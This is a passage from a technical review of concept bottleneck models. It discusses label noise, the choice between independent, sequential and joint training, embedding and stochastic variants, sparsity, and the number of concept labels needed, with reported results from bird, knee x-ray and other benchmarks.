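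It takes less effort to offer annotators "unsure" as a third answer. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) does this for images of digits, counting a "yes" as 1 and an "unsure" as 0.5 before turning each annotator's answers into probabilities. The usual loss for yes-or-no concepts can take these in-between values without modification.

The benefit for the finished model is less clear. Collins and colleagues found that training on uncertain labels made models better at using uncertain corrections, but that too much uncertainty in training did harm. On chest x-rays, the value they assigned to "uncertain" labels in training hardly mattered, partly because only 5% of the labels were uncertain.

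### What wrong labels do to a model

For a simple linear case, Koh and colleagues worked out how much noise in the concepts reduces the benefit of having a bottleneck. Let the input have d numbers and the model k concepts, and let σ_C² and σ_Y² be the noise variances of the concepts and the target. Compare the excess error (the error beyond the unavoidable minimum) of a bottleneck with that of an ordinary model. With very many training examples,

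excess error of bottleneck / excess error of ordinary model ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts and 1,000 input numbers, the bottleneck's excess error is at most 1% of the ordinary model's if the concepts are noiseless. This bound rises to about 50% if the concepts are as noisy as the target, and to 90% if their noise variance is nine times the target's.

Deep networks can do much worse than this. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped a random share of the concept labels in the bird and animal data, then trained CBMs on the altered data.

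| Labels flipped | Birds: concept accuracy | Birds: task accuracy | Animals: concept accuracy | Animals: task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

The bird model is almost useless even though its concept accuracy is 85.4%. The animal model probably does better because it has about 750 images per class, compared with about 60 for the birds, so random errors have more chance to average out.

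Much of the damage occurs because the concepts are rare. Suppose an attribute is present in 10% of photographs and 20% of its labels are flipped. Of every 100 photographs, 8 keep a correct "present" label, while 18 of the 90 without the attribute gain an incorrect one. More than two thirds of the "present" labels are then wrong, even though 80% of all labels are right.

The harm was also concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which Park and colleagues called susceptible because they lost more accuracy than the average concept. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 66.5% on the susceptible concepts and 99.0% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the target predictor were all susceptible. Anyone who can afford a second round of labelling would presumably do well to start with the concepts that have the largest weights.

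Annotators confuse similar labels, such as red and rufous, rather than flipping labels at random. Park and colleagues also corrupted labels within groups such as wing colour, which is closer to these mistakes, and the results were broadly similar. They seem to have flipped labels after the species vote, which would have cancelled most of the flips if it had come afterwards. So the figures are a better guide to a project with one label per image and no vote than to the bird data as researchers normally use them.

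Task accuracy can stay high even when wrong labels have badly damaged the concept predictions. For the models in the table, the concept detector and the target predictor were trained separately. When Park and colleagues trained the two together on the animals, flipping 40% of the labels lowered task accuracy only from 88.8% to 81.7%, but concept accuracy fell from 77.8% to 57.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With concept accuracy that low, the model's explanations were close to worthless.

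Penaloza and colleagues saw a milder version of this with more realistic errors. They flipped 10% of the labels that the bird annotators had rated most certain and up to 40% of those rated least certain. Task accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 73.3%, while the concepts' average AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.876. They also point out that model builders often crop training images at random, which creates wrong labels when a crop cuts off the bird's tail but the tail's label stays.

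Changes to training can recover some of the loss. Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for network weights that still work well when changed slightly. With 20% of the bird labels flipped, it raised task accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%, far short of the 74.3% reached with clean labels.

Penaloza and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their method draws a concept value at random from the detector's prediction and updates the network only if the value differs from the label. If the detector gives the recorded label a probability p, the usual loss updates the network with a strength proportional to 1 − p, and the new one with a strength proportional to (1 − p)². At p = 0.5, the new update is half as strong as the usual one. At p = 0.1, where the detector's prediction contradicts the label, it is still 90% as strong, so the method doesn't ignore such labels. With the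 certainty-based errors, it reached a task accuracy of 79.3% and an AUC of 0.913. Part of that advantage is unrelated to noise, since the method also reached 80.0% without added errors. On the celebrity faces, it improved task accuracy but lowered the concepts' AUC from 0.873 to 0.857.

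## Training the concept detector and the target predictor

In the label-noise experiments, the damage from the same wrong labels depended on whether the researchers trained the concept detector and the target predictor separately or together. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In the formulas below, training example i has an image xᵢ, concept labels cᵢⱼ and a target yᵢ. L_C measures the error on one concept, and L_Y measures the error on the target.

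### Independent, sequential and joint training

*Independent training* fits the two parts without any contact between them:

g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ), and f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ).

The target predictor f learns from the recorded concept labels, but when the model is in use it receives the detector's estimates instead.

*Sequential training* fits g in the same way, then freezes it and fits f to its outputs:

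f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

If the detector often misses hardened bone, f can learn to give that concept less weight.

*Joint training* fits both parts at once:

f and g minimise Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)].

Errors on the target now change the detector too, and λ sets the weight given to errors on the concept labels. Suppose a knee has a bone-spur label of 1 and a severity grade of 2, where the extra severity comes from a finding that isn't on the concept list. Suppose also that f uses the detector's spur value z as the predicted grade. With squared errors, the loss for this knee is (z − 2)² + λ(z − 1)², which is smallest at z = (2 + λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 9 the detector outputs 1.1, close to the label. With λ = 1 it outputs 1.5, and with λ = 0 it outputs 2, which matches the grade but is twice the spur label.

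As λ goes to zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer. Joint training becomes sequential training as λ goes to infinity, because the detector can no longer depart from the labels to improve target prediction.

Builders have to find a good λ by trial. Koh and colleagues kept the value that gave the highest task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. That value was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. The value doesn't carry over from one task to another. On the knees, λ = 0.01 produced concept values that matched the true ones poorly. More weight on the concepts doesn't always lower task accuracy. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), adding the concept loss consistently improved task performance over training on the task loss alone.

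Independent training suits a model whose users will correct many of its concepts, because f was trained on true concept values, which are what corrections supply. It also works when no single dataset has images, concept labels and targets, since g needs only images with concept labels and f needs only concept labels with targets. However, f isn't trained on the detector's mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) treats sequential training as a compromise, in which f learns from the kind of input it will get in use but training on the target still doesn't change the concepts. Joint training suits a builder who cares most about predicting the target. The choice sometimes makes little difference. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), joint training did about as well as independent training at spotting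 defects in industrial products. Knab and colleagues found no dominant scheme among the papers they surveyed.

### The accuracy results of 2020

Koh and colleagues trained all three versions on both of their tasks. The knee columns give the root mean square error, and the bird columns give the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Knees: grade | Knees: concepts | Birds: species | Birds: concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
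| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

On the knee data, the training scheme made little difference, and every bottleneck model was at least as accurate as the ordinary network. On the bird data, the independently trained model was 6.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the jointly trained model was 2.4 points less accurate.

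Joint training slightly reduced concept accuracy on the knee data, as one would expect, but slightly improved it on the bird data. The improvement probably came from labelling the bird concepts by species, which means that recognising the species helps the detector predict them.

A newer experiment on the same birds found a much larger drop in concept accuracy. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) used a network that scores each concept from a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, too small to show the whole bird. They trained it first on the concepts alone, then on concepts and species together. Adding the species loss raised the species accuracy of a linear classifier fitted to the concept scores from 43% to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Perhaps the two losses conflict more when the detector can't reduce both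 by recognising the species from the whole picture.

### Scores, probabilities and hard values

The formulas leave open what kind of number passes from g to f. For a yes-or-no concept, the detector first computes an unbounded score ℓ, also called a logit, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ). Rounding the probability gives a hard value, 0 or 1. Here are two photographs of birds with black wings:

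| What f receives | Photograph A | Photograph B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unbounded score | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Hard value | 1 | 1 |

Unbounded scores are the easiest to train with but awkward for users, because no particular score means "present". To mark a concept as present, Koh and colleagues chose the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data.

Probabilities are easier to read than unbounded scores, and a user can enter 0 or 1. But they make the detector harder to train, because the error signal from the target has to pass back through the sigmoid, which multiplies it by the slope p(1 − p). The slope is 0.09 for photograph A and about 0.01 for photograph B, so little of the signal reaches the detector when it is already confident. Koh and colleagues suspect that this is why their joint bird model had a higher species error rate with probabilities (22.4%)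 than with unbounded scores (19.9%).

With hard values, f makes the same prediction for photographs A and B because rounding removes the extra information that decimals can carry. But rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so no error signal passes back through it. Joint training therefore needs a workaround. A common one is to set each concept randomly to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, average the predictions over several draws, and use a smooth approximation to compute the slopes.

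Using hard concept values instead of probabilities may lower accuracy only slightly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) trained models both ways on the same data. Task accuracy was 67.5% with probabilities and 67.3% with hard values on the birds, and 39.3% and 38.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of a hundred kinds of object. The loss can be far larger when the concepts are incomplete.

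All three formats blur the difference between a concept that is visibly absent, one for which the evidence is weak, and one whose presence nobody can determine. Knab and colleagues point out that a value near zero may mean any of these.

### Concept embedding models

The concept embedding model, which outdid a plain CBM on the celebrity faces, comes from Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*. It represents each concept by a vector and processes a photograph in five steps:

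1. A network computes a general representation h of the photograph.
2. For each concept j, two small layers turn h into two vectors of m numbers each, vⱼ⁺ for "present" and vⱼ⁻ for "absent".
3. A scoring function, the same for all concepts, computes the probability pⱼ that the concept is present from these two vectors.
4. The model mixes the vectors in proportion to the probability: vⱼ = pⱼvⱼ⁺ + (1 − pⱼ)vⱼ⁻.
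5. It strings the mixed vectors of all k concepts together and passes these k × m numbers to a linear target predictor.

Suppose that for "black wing" the "present" vector is (2, 1), the "absent" vector is (0, −1) and the probability is 0.1. The target predictor then receives 0.1 × (2, 1) + 0.9 × (0, −1) = (0.2, −0.8). If a user marks the wing as black, the probability becomes 1 and the predictor receives (2, 1).

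Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues train the concept detector and target predictor jointly, applying the concept loss to the predicted probabilities. During training, they also correct concepts at random, giving each predicted probability a 25% chance of being replaced by the concept's label. When the replacement label is 1, the mixture equals the "present" vector, so the task loss adjusts that vector but not the "absent" one. This trains the target predictor on the kind of input that a user's correction produces. Random correction didn't help the other bottleneck models they tried.

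On the celebrity faces, the embedding model was about five percentage points more accurate even than a network trained without concepts.

However, the vectors depend on the photograph, so "black wing: present" can stand for different numbers each time. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for "white wings", they found separate clusters for birds with and without white wings, each containing smaller clusters by species. They also trained on only 28 of the 112 bird attributes, then fitted linear classifiers to the vectors to predict the other 84. The classifiers were right 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a model that adds unlabelled units to an ordinary bottleneck. They take this as a sign that the vectors are interpretable. It also means that a vector named after one attribute helps to reveal attributes that nobody listed. The user sees only the probability,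 and so can't tell which of this information the target predictor used.

### Models that learn which concepts go together

All the models so far predict each concept separately after processing the image. But concepts are correlated, and a bird whose main colour is yellow probably has a yellow crown too. One way to capture these correlations is to predict the concepts in a fixed order, with each prediction taking the earlier ones as input. Such *autoregressive* models are slow because they predict concepts one at a time.

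Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead treat the unbounded scores as random. For each image, the network puts out an average score for every concept, μ(x), and a covariance matrix Σ(x), which records how strongly the scores vary together:

ℓ ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)), and concept j is present with probability 1/(1 + e^−ℓⱼ).

The model draws a set of scores from this normal distribution, draws hard concept values from the scores, and predicts the target. It repeats this many times and averages the predictions.

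The covariance lets new information about one concept change the prediction for another. For example, suppose the average scores are −0.5 for "mainly yellow" and −0.4 for "yellow crown", each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If new information raises the first score by 2, to 1.5, the expected second score rises by 0.8 × 2, to 1.2. The probability of a yellow crown then goes from 40% to 77%, whereas an ordinary CBM would leave it at 40% because the new information wasn't about the crown.

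The training loss has a concept part, a task part and a penalty on the off-diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹. A zero entry means that two scores are unrelated once all the others are known, so the penalty favours fewer links between scores. The matrix can be different for every image or the same for the whole dataset. People can inspect a shared matrix, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend separate ones by default because they adapt to each image. The number of distinct entries grows quickly, from 6,328 for 112 concepts to 398,278 for the 892 concepts they used with CIFAR-100.

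Without corrections, these models are not much more accurate than simpler ones. On the bird dataset, the version with a matrix per image reached 69.9%, compared with 67.7% for a plain model with hard concept values, 69.6% for an embedding model and 69.2% for an autoregressive one. Their main advantage is that correcting one concept also updates related concepts.

A builder can add the covariance to a CBM that is already trained. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) froze a finished bird model and trained only a small module that predicts the covariance. This took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours for a stochastic model trained from scratch, and accuracy rose from 67.4% to 68.4%. Switching the module off restores the original model's predictions exactly, which could matter for a medical model that a regulator has already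 approved. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this only on the bird data.

Park objects that the normal distribution makes exact calculation impossible, so stochastic CBMs have to estimate their loss by sampling and approximate the updates to related concepts. Park instead uses a set of typical combinations of concepts, called latent classes. The network estimates how well each class fits the image and treats the concepts as independent within each class. Suppose an image is equally likely to belong to an "all black" or an "all yellow" class, and that black wings and black crowns each have a probability of 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second. The crown then has a 50% chance of being black. Learning that the wings are black raises the probability of the "all black" class to 0.9, and the chance of a black crown to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

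The latent classes need no labels of their own. One class found by the bird model contains six uniformly black species from three families. Accuracy on the birds was 72.4%, compared with 69.9% for the best stochastic CBM in the same test. Part of the gain may come from the loss function, because Park's joint training also includes the task loss from independent training, which fits f to the true concept labels.

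None of this supplies information missing from the concept list. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds unnamed variables to the same normal distribution, so they can help predict the target and shift when a concept changes. If these variables depend too strongly on the concepts, though, they mostly repeat information the concepts already contain.

### How current models compare with unconstrained networks

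Bird accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because Koh and colleagues used a larger image network than many later papers did. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pretrained image network for all its models. Its new model, CREAM, lets the builder specify which classes and other concepts each concept may influence, and can add a side channel for information outside the concepts. The table gives task accuracy. "True concepts" is a linear classifier that receives the concept labels themselves.

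| Model | Clothes, 8 concepts | Clothes, 11 concepts | Birds, 112 concepts | Smiling, 7 concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained network | 92.7% | 92.7% | 74.9% | 78.5% |
| True concepts | 60.0% | 100% | 100% | 84.5% |
| Plain CBM, soft values | 91.2% | 92.0% | 73.8% | 79.3% |
| Autoregressive, hard values | 52.3% | 90.7% | 67.0% | 81.4% |
| Stochastic, hard values | 57.7% | 90.8% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
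| CREAM with side channel | 92.4% | 92.4% | 72.9% | 80.9% |

The plain CBM stays within about 1.5 percentage points of the unconstrained network on every task, and slightly beats it at recognising smiles. The models with hard concept values lose four to eight points on the bird task. Their accuracy falls sharply on the clothing task with eight concepts, because the true concepts identify only 60% of the items. The plain CBM's 91.2% on that task must therefore come partly from something other than the concepts.

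Its accuracy on the birds also came with poor concept predictions, which were 80.9% accurate, compared with 94.2% for the autoregressive model, whose target predictor trains independently. The stochastic model took about 9 times as long to train as the plain CBM, and the autoregressive model about 14 times as long. Vandenhirtz and colleagues had measured no extra training time for either. The results may differ because Kalampalikis and colleagues froze the image network, so the concept layers made up most of the remaining work.

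Saralajew and colleagues found similar accuracies on the birds in 2026, with 72.6% for a joint CBM and 76.9% for an embedding model. But they doubt that the attributes explain these accuracies. Classifying birds from the true concepts gives 100% accuracy in the table because every species has its own fixed set of labels. When they used the original labels for each photograph, the best classifier identified only 37.5% of the birds. Those labels are noisy, and an image model may detect gradations that yes-or-no labels don't record, so 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit. Still, matching an unconstrained network on this dataset is weak evidence that a model can name a bird from its visible attributes.

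Some recent models match the accuracy of unconstrained networks without human concept labels. *AnyBottle* (2026) works in rounds, adding concepts where a bottleneck model's predictions still differ from those of an unconstrained "teacher" network. It matched the teacher's accuracy on most of six image datasets, exceeded it on one, and came within two points on two others, with far fewer concepts than competing methods.

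### Linear predictors, small networks and rules

The target predictor determines how a reader can work out the answer from the concept values. A linear predictor lets the reader add up the concepts' contributions, as in the knee example, but it can't express every rule. Suppose a machine is faulty when exactly one of two valves is open, and the predictor reports a fault when w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b is positive. One open valve must give a fault, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. With both valves closed there is no fault, so b is negative. Subtracting b from the sum therefore makes it larger, so w₁ + w₂ + b is also positive, and the predictor wrongly reports a fault when both valves are open.

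A small network can learn this rule, but its weights are harder to read. On the knee data, replacing the three-layer network with a linear predictor left accuracy about the same, but corrections helped less, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. An embedding model can also solve the valve problem with a linear predictor, because its vectors can carry the combined result. The detector then computes that combination, and the reader cannot see how.

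Logical rules are another option. A rule such as "faulty if exactly one valve is open" is easier to check than any set of weights. But rules work most naturally with hard values, which make training harder, and few published models use them. CREAM takes a middle course by fixing the permitted links in advance and learning their strengths. For clothes, "T-shirt" depends directly on only one concept, "tops". Without the side channel, restricting the links cut accuracy on the eight-concept task from about 90% to 57%, close to the accuracy achievable with the true concepts.

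### What sparsity does for the reader

A linear predictor for the birds has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, and a full explanation of one species score has 112 terms, more than most people would read. A sparse predictor sets most of the weights to zero. The usual method adds a penalty, γ Σ|w|, to the task loss. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force γ, however small the weight already is. A weight ends up at exactly zero if moving it away from zero would lower the task loss by less than it raises the penalty. Some researchers instead fix the number of concepts that may count towards an answer, called effective concepts, and *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a test with only five.

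Showing the largest terms of a dense predictor is not the same thing. Park explains one prediction, a rose-breasted grosbeak, by its eight largest contributions, each measured against the average training image:

contribution of concept j = wⱼ × (pⱼ − average pⱼ).

Subtracting a concept's average value lets its absence count as evidence. If 60% of birds have a solid-coloured belly and the weight is −2, a bird without one gets −2 × (0 − 0.6) = +1.2. Five of the grosbeak's eight largest contributions come from absent concepts, and the largest of these is "not a solid belly pattern". The other 104 attributes can still affect the score, and their many small contributions can add up to more than the few large ones. A sparse model uses only a few attributes, so a short list can include every contribution to the score.

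A concept with zero weight may still be related to the target. If black wings and black crowns nearly always occur together, the penalty may keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different training set could reverse the choice. Knab and colleagues also describe methods that limit how many concepts are active for each image, rather than how many have nonzero weights. They found few systematic comparisons of the two approaches, so it is unclear which gives readers the better explanation.

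## How many labelled examples a concept needs

How many concept labels a detector needs to learn a concept is a separate question from whether having those labels reduces the number of training examples needed for the target. Concept labels can reduce the number of x-rays needed by thousands, yet themselves number in the tens of thousands, as happened with the knee x-rays.

### A rare concept

If 2% of x-rays show a cyst and a radiologist labels 1,000 x-rays, about 20 will be positive. A detector that marks every x-ray "absent" is right 98% of the time, and one that has learned to recognize some cysts can be less accurate. The second column below is for a detector that finds 12 of the 20 cysts and raises 30 false alarms.

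| Measure | Always "absent" | Finds 12 of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 96.2% |
| Recall (share of cysts found) | 0% | 60% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are right) | undefined | 29% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.39 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 78% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. The useless detector scores poorly on every measure except plain accuracy, including AUC, which is 0.5 for any detector that gives every image the same score. But a mediocre detector can still have a high AUC. With 980 negatives, an AUC of 0.95 means that an average of 49 negatives rank above each positive. Average precision is stricter because it is high only if the positives come near the top of the ranking. A random ranking has an average precision of about 2% here.

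The test set needs positive examples too. If it also has 20, a measured recall of 60% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the true recall could be as low as 40% or as high as 80%. Finding 200 positives would mean labelling about 10,000 randomly chosen x-rays.

Builders can give each positive example more weight in training. Koh and colleagues weighted each bird attribute's loss by the ratio of absent to present labels, about nine to one on average. This discourages the detector from always predicting "absent" but adds no information about what the attribute looks like.

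A thousand positive labels may come from far fewer independent cases. The knee findings that Koh and colleagues dropped for lack of positives were present in at most 5% of the 21,340 training observations, or 1,067. Those observations came from 2,456 patients, an average of more than four observations per knee. If a cyst persists from one visit to the next, 1,067 positives could come from as few as 250 knees.

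### What else raises the number

Wrong labels increase the number of labelled examples needed. If annotators flip each label with probability γ, the difference in how often two groups of images get the label "present" shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2γ. Detecting this smaller difference equally reliably takes roughly 1/(1 − 2γ)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many when annotators flip 20% of labels and 25 times as many at 40%. The factor is larger still for rare concepts, because false positives outnumber the true ones. In the label-noise experiments of Park and colleagues, flipping 40% of the bird labels left most attributes marked "present" about 2,000 times, regardless of how rare they were.

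The number of labelled examples a concept needs also depends on how hard the concept is to see, which depends on what the network has already learned. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) trained bird models on top of a pretrained image network whose weights they froze. For about half of the photographs, every model got at least 15 of the 112 attributes wrong. Opsahl and Antun blame ambiguous labels, but the frozen weights are probably a large part of the problem, because Koh and colleagues used the same labels, adjusted the whole pretrained network, and got only three or four attributes wrong per photograph.

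Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, tested this more directly with CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. On rendered cartoon birds, freezing all of CLIP instead of training its last block lowered the mean average precision of the concepts from 99.4% to 63.4%. On photographs of everyday objects, where the concepts are parts such as a lamp's shade, precision fell only from 88.5% to 82.7%. CLIP's features presumably suit ordinary photographs better than cartoon birds.

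Each added concept requires another judgement per image, but the same images can be used for every concept. The rarest concept determines how many images the builder needs. Getting 100 positives of a concept that appears in 2% of images takes about 5,000 images, and labelling ten concepts on each takes 50,000 judgements. Labelling the common concepts on only the first 1,000 images would save most of this work. Concepts that nearly always occur together need even more images, because few images show one without the other.

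### Accuracy with a fraction of the labels

In the 2026 revision of *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue trained three models on the birds with all, 20% and 10% of the concept labels. Each pair of figures below gives concept accuracy, then species accuracy.

| Model | All labels | 20% of labels | 10% of labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain CBM | 90.8% / 65.3% | 89.6% / 24.1% | 85.5% / 10.4% |
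| Concept embedding model | 91.5% / 68.8% | 90.1% / 60.7% | 90.1% / 59.4% |
| LDCBM | 90.6% / 68.7% | 88.5% / 63.7% | 88.3% / 63.5% |

LDCBM is a plain CBM with an extra term in the training loss. The researchers sort the filters in one layer of the network into 16 groups, where each filter responds to some visual pattern. The extra term lowers the loss when filters respond alike within a group and differently across groups. With 10% of the labels, LDCBM kept 92% of the species accuracy it had with all of them, compared with 86% for the embedding model and 16% for the plain CBM.

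Huang and colleagues link this to how consistently the filters in a group respond to the same concept. The models rank in the same order on that measure, with LDCBM at 0.858, the embedding model at 0.759 and the plain CBM at 0.610. But the ranking covers only three models, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that each setting in the table is a single training run. The embedding model's result may also have another cause, since its vectors can carry information about the species that it learns without concept labels.

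A fall from 65% to 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but other experiments don't show such a large drop. Park, who developed the latent-class model, removed bird labels at random and left the missing ones out of the loss. Over three runs, the plain CBM's average species accuracy was 67.5% with no labels missing, 67.4% with 30% missing, 66.6% with half missing and 65.3% with 70% missing.

A sharp drop in accuracy between 30% and 20% of the labels seems unlikely because the usual bird labels are so repetitive, though it is possible because the two experiments stop at different fractions. The usual training split has about 24 photographs per species, all with the same labels. If a builder keeps a random 10% of the labels, the chance that a given attribute of a given species loses all 24 labels is 0.9²⁴, or 8%, so most of the information about the species remains. I suspect the collapse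 has more to do with how the plain CBM was trained than with how many labels a CBM needs.

The same repetition makes the bird curves a poor guide to other projects. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels match the original labels for each photograph only about 82% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes and some from hidden body parts. A detector can therefore score well above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species. This means the curves partly measure how many labels a network needs to learn 200 species descriptions, rather than to recognise a visible feature such as a striped wing.

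Yan and colleagues used labels for individual images on six datasets. They kept the class labels on all the images but the concept labels on only a random share of them. The table shows their results for a plain model, trained only on the concept and class losses, with one run per setting. "Precision" is the mean average precision of the concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts | Images with concept labels at 5% | Precision at 5% | Precision at 25% | Precision at 100% | Task accuracy at 5% | Task accuracy at 100% |
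| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building façades | 15 | 53 | 44.3% | 64.9% | 79.0% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Animal and vehicle parts | 34 | 260 | 80.6% | 86.2% | 90.1% | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Object parts | 133 | 619 | 76.1% | 86.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| Faces | 38 | 1,187 | 63.5% | 69.1% | 73.4% | 42.0% | 40.9% |
| Cartoon birds | 26 | 2,250 | 97.4% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 95.4% | 94.6% |
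| Bird photographs | 312 | 200 | 23.1% | 29.2% | 32.8% | 85.6% | 86.2% |

Task accuracy barely changes, because every image still has its class label and the model can learn the classes from those. The concept scores show that 53 labelled façades were not enough, which someone checking only task accuracy would miss. Those scores were still rising when no labels were left to add.

For the cartoon birds, 2,250 labelled images gave a precision of 97.4%, while for the photographs all 3,994 labelled images gave only 32.8%. The cartoon labels come from the program that drew the birds, so they contain no mistakes. In the photographs, many of the 312 attributes are rare, and a single non-expert labelled each image. Wrong test labels also limit the score that even a perfect detector could reach. Twenty times as many labels raised precision by less than ten points, so for data like these, paying a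 second person to label each photograph might be better than paying for more photographs.

A small fraction of the labels can also be a large number. In another experiment, Park used a frozen CLIP network and concept labels that CLIP had produced. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, a plain CBM with hard values reached 87.4% accuracy with 3% of the labels and 86.8% with all of them. On CIFAR-100, using only 3% lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 57.6%. But each dataset has 50,000 training photographs, so 3% is still up to 1,500 labels per concept. The labels were also unusually easy to learn, since they came from the network that supplied the features.

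How a builder spreads a fixed number of labels can affect accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same CBM reached 60.3% with a random 10% of the labels scattered over all the images, but 53.7% with complete labels on 10% of the images. With scattered labels, the detector trains on a greater variety of images, but the labels may take longer to collect, because an annotator who has already opened an image can answer several questions about it quickly. Park's latent-class model did about equally well either way (60.9% and 61.2%), perhaps because complete labels help it learn which concepts occur together. If a builder keeps a random 30% of the labels, any given pair of concepts has both labels on only 9% of the images. On the birds, the accuracy of Park's model fell from 70.8% with half the labels missing to 65.6% with 70% missing.

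None of these experiments gives a number of labelled examples that a builder could apply to a new concept. Semi-supervised and active learning can reduce the number needed, and *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) addresses the question theoretically.

### Whether concept labels save training examples

Koh and colleagues retrained their models on random subsets of the data to test whether concept labels reduce the number of examples needed to predict the target. On the knee data, a sequentially trained CBM given about 25% of the examples predicted the grade about as well as the ordinary network given all of them. The gain was small on the bird data. There, the joint CBM was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network when data were scarce, and the independent and sequential CBMs were less accurate than both at every data size. To save computation,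 Koh and colleagues kept the training settings that had worked best on the full data, so a model tuned for each subset might do better.

For the knee x-rays, the bottleneck model uses a quarter of the training and validation data, or about 6,300 observations, which saves about 18,800 x-rays. But labelling ten findings on each of the 6,300 takes 63,000 concept labels. The bottleneck is cheaper if one concept label costs less than about 30% of the cost of obtaining and grading another x-ray. That is plausible when each new example requires another patient visit, but much less so when the examples are free photographs.

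The difference between the tasks is probably because the knee labels give information about each knee that the grade leaves out, whereas a bird's species already determines its labels. The knee task also has only ten concepts, and radiologists use them directly to assign the grade.

Opsahl and Antun found that models needed fewer labelled examples when the target predictor had a side channel in addition to the concepts. They generated pictures of two shapes in which colours, outlines and other features served as nine concepts, and trained networks from scratch on 50 to 250 pictures per class. Their models generally beat both a plain CBM and an ordinary network, including on subsets of the birds. The shapes were a favourable case, because each concept had a 98% chance of taking the value typical of its class. With a side channel, correcting a concept also no longer controls all the information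 about it that reaches the predictor.

### The saving in a linear model

The linear analysis that Koh and colleagues used to study noisy concepts also shows where a saving can come from. Take d = 1,000 input numbers, k = 10 concepts, a target noise variance σ_Y² of 1 and a concept noise variance σ_C² of 0.1. Their bound on the bottleneck's excess error, relative to the ordinary model's, then comes to

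((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²) = (0.01 + 0.1) / 1.1 = 0.1.

The ordinary model estimates 1,000 weights from the targets, which contain both kinds of noise. For a large number of examples n, its excess error is about d(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/n. The bottleneck uses the concept labels to learn how inputs map to concepts, which adds about dσ_C²/n to its excess error. It then uses the targets to estimate only ten weights, which adds at most kσ_Y²/n. Dividing the bottleneck's total excess error by the ordinary model's gives the bound. Because both excess errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, the bottleneck needs about a tenth as many examples to reach the same excess error.

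The improvement in total error is much smaller. With 10,000 examples, the bottleneck's excess error is about 0.011 and the other model's is about 0.11, but both also have an unavoidable error of 1.1, so the bottleneck's total error is only about 8% lower. With a million examples, the two models have practically the same total error.

The analysis assumes normally distributed inputs, concepts that are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and a target that is a linear function of the concepts plus noise. Both models are also linear, so they have the correct form ("well-specified"). The bottleneck's two parts are trained independently, with n examples each. Unlike an annotator's mistake, the concept noise is part of the true concept value and affects the target. Mistakes would presumably do more harm, because the target predictor would learn distorted weights.

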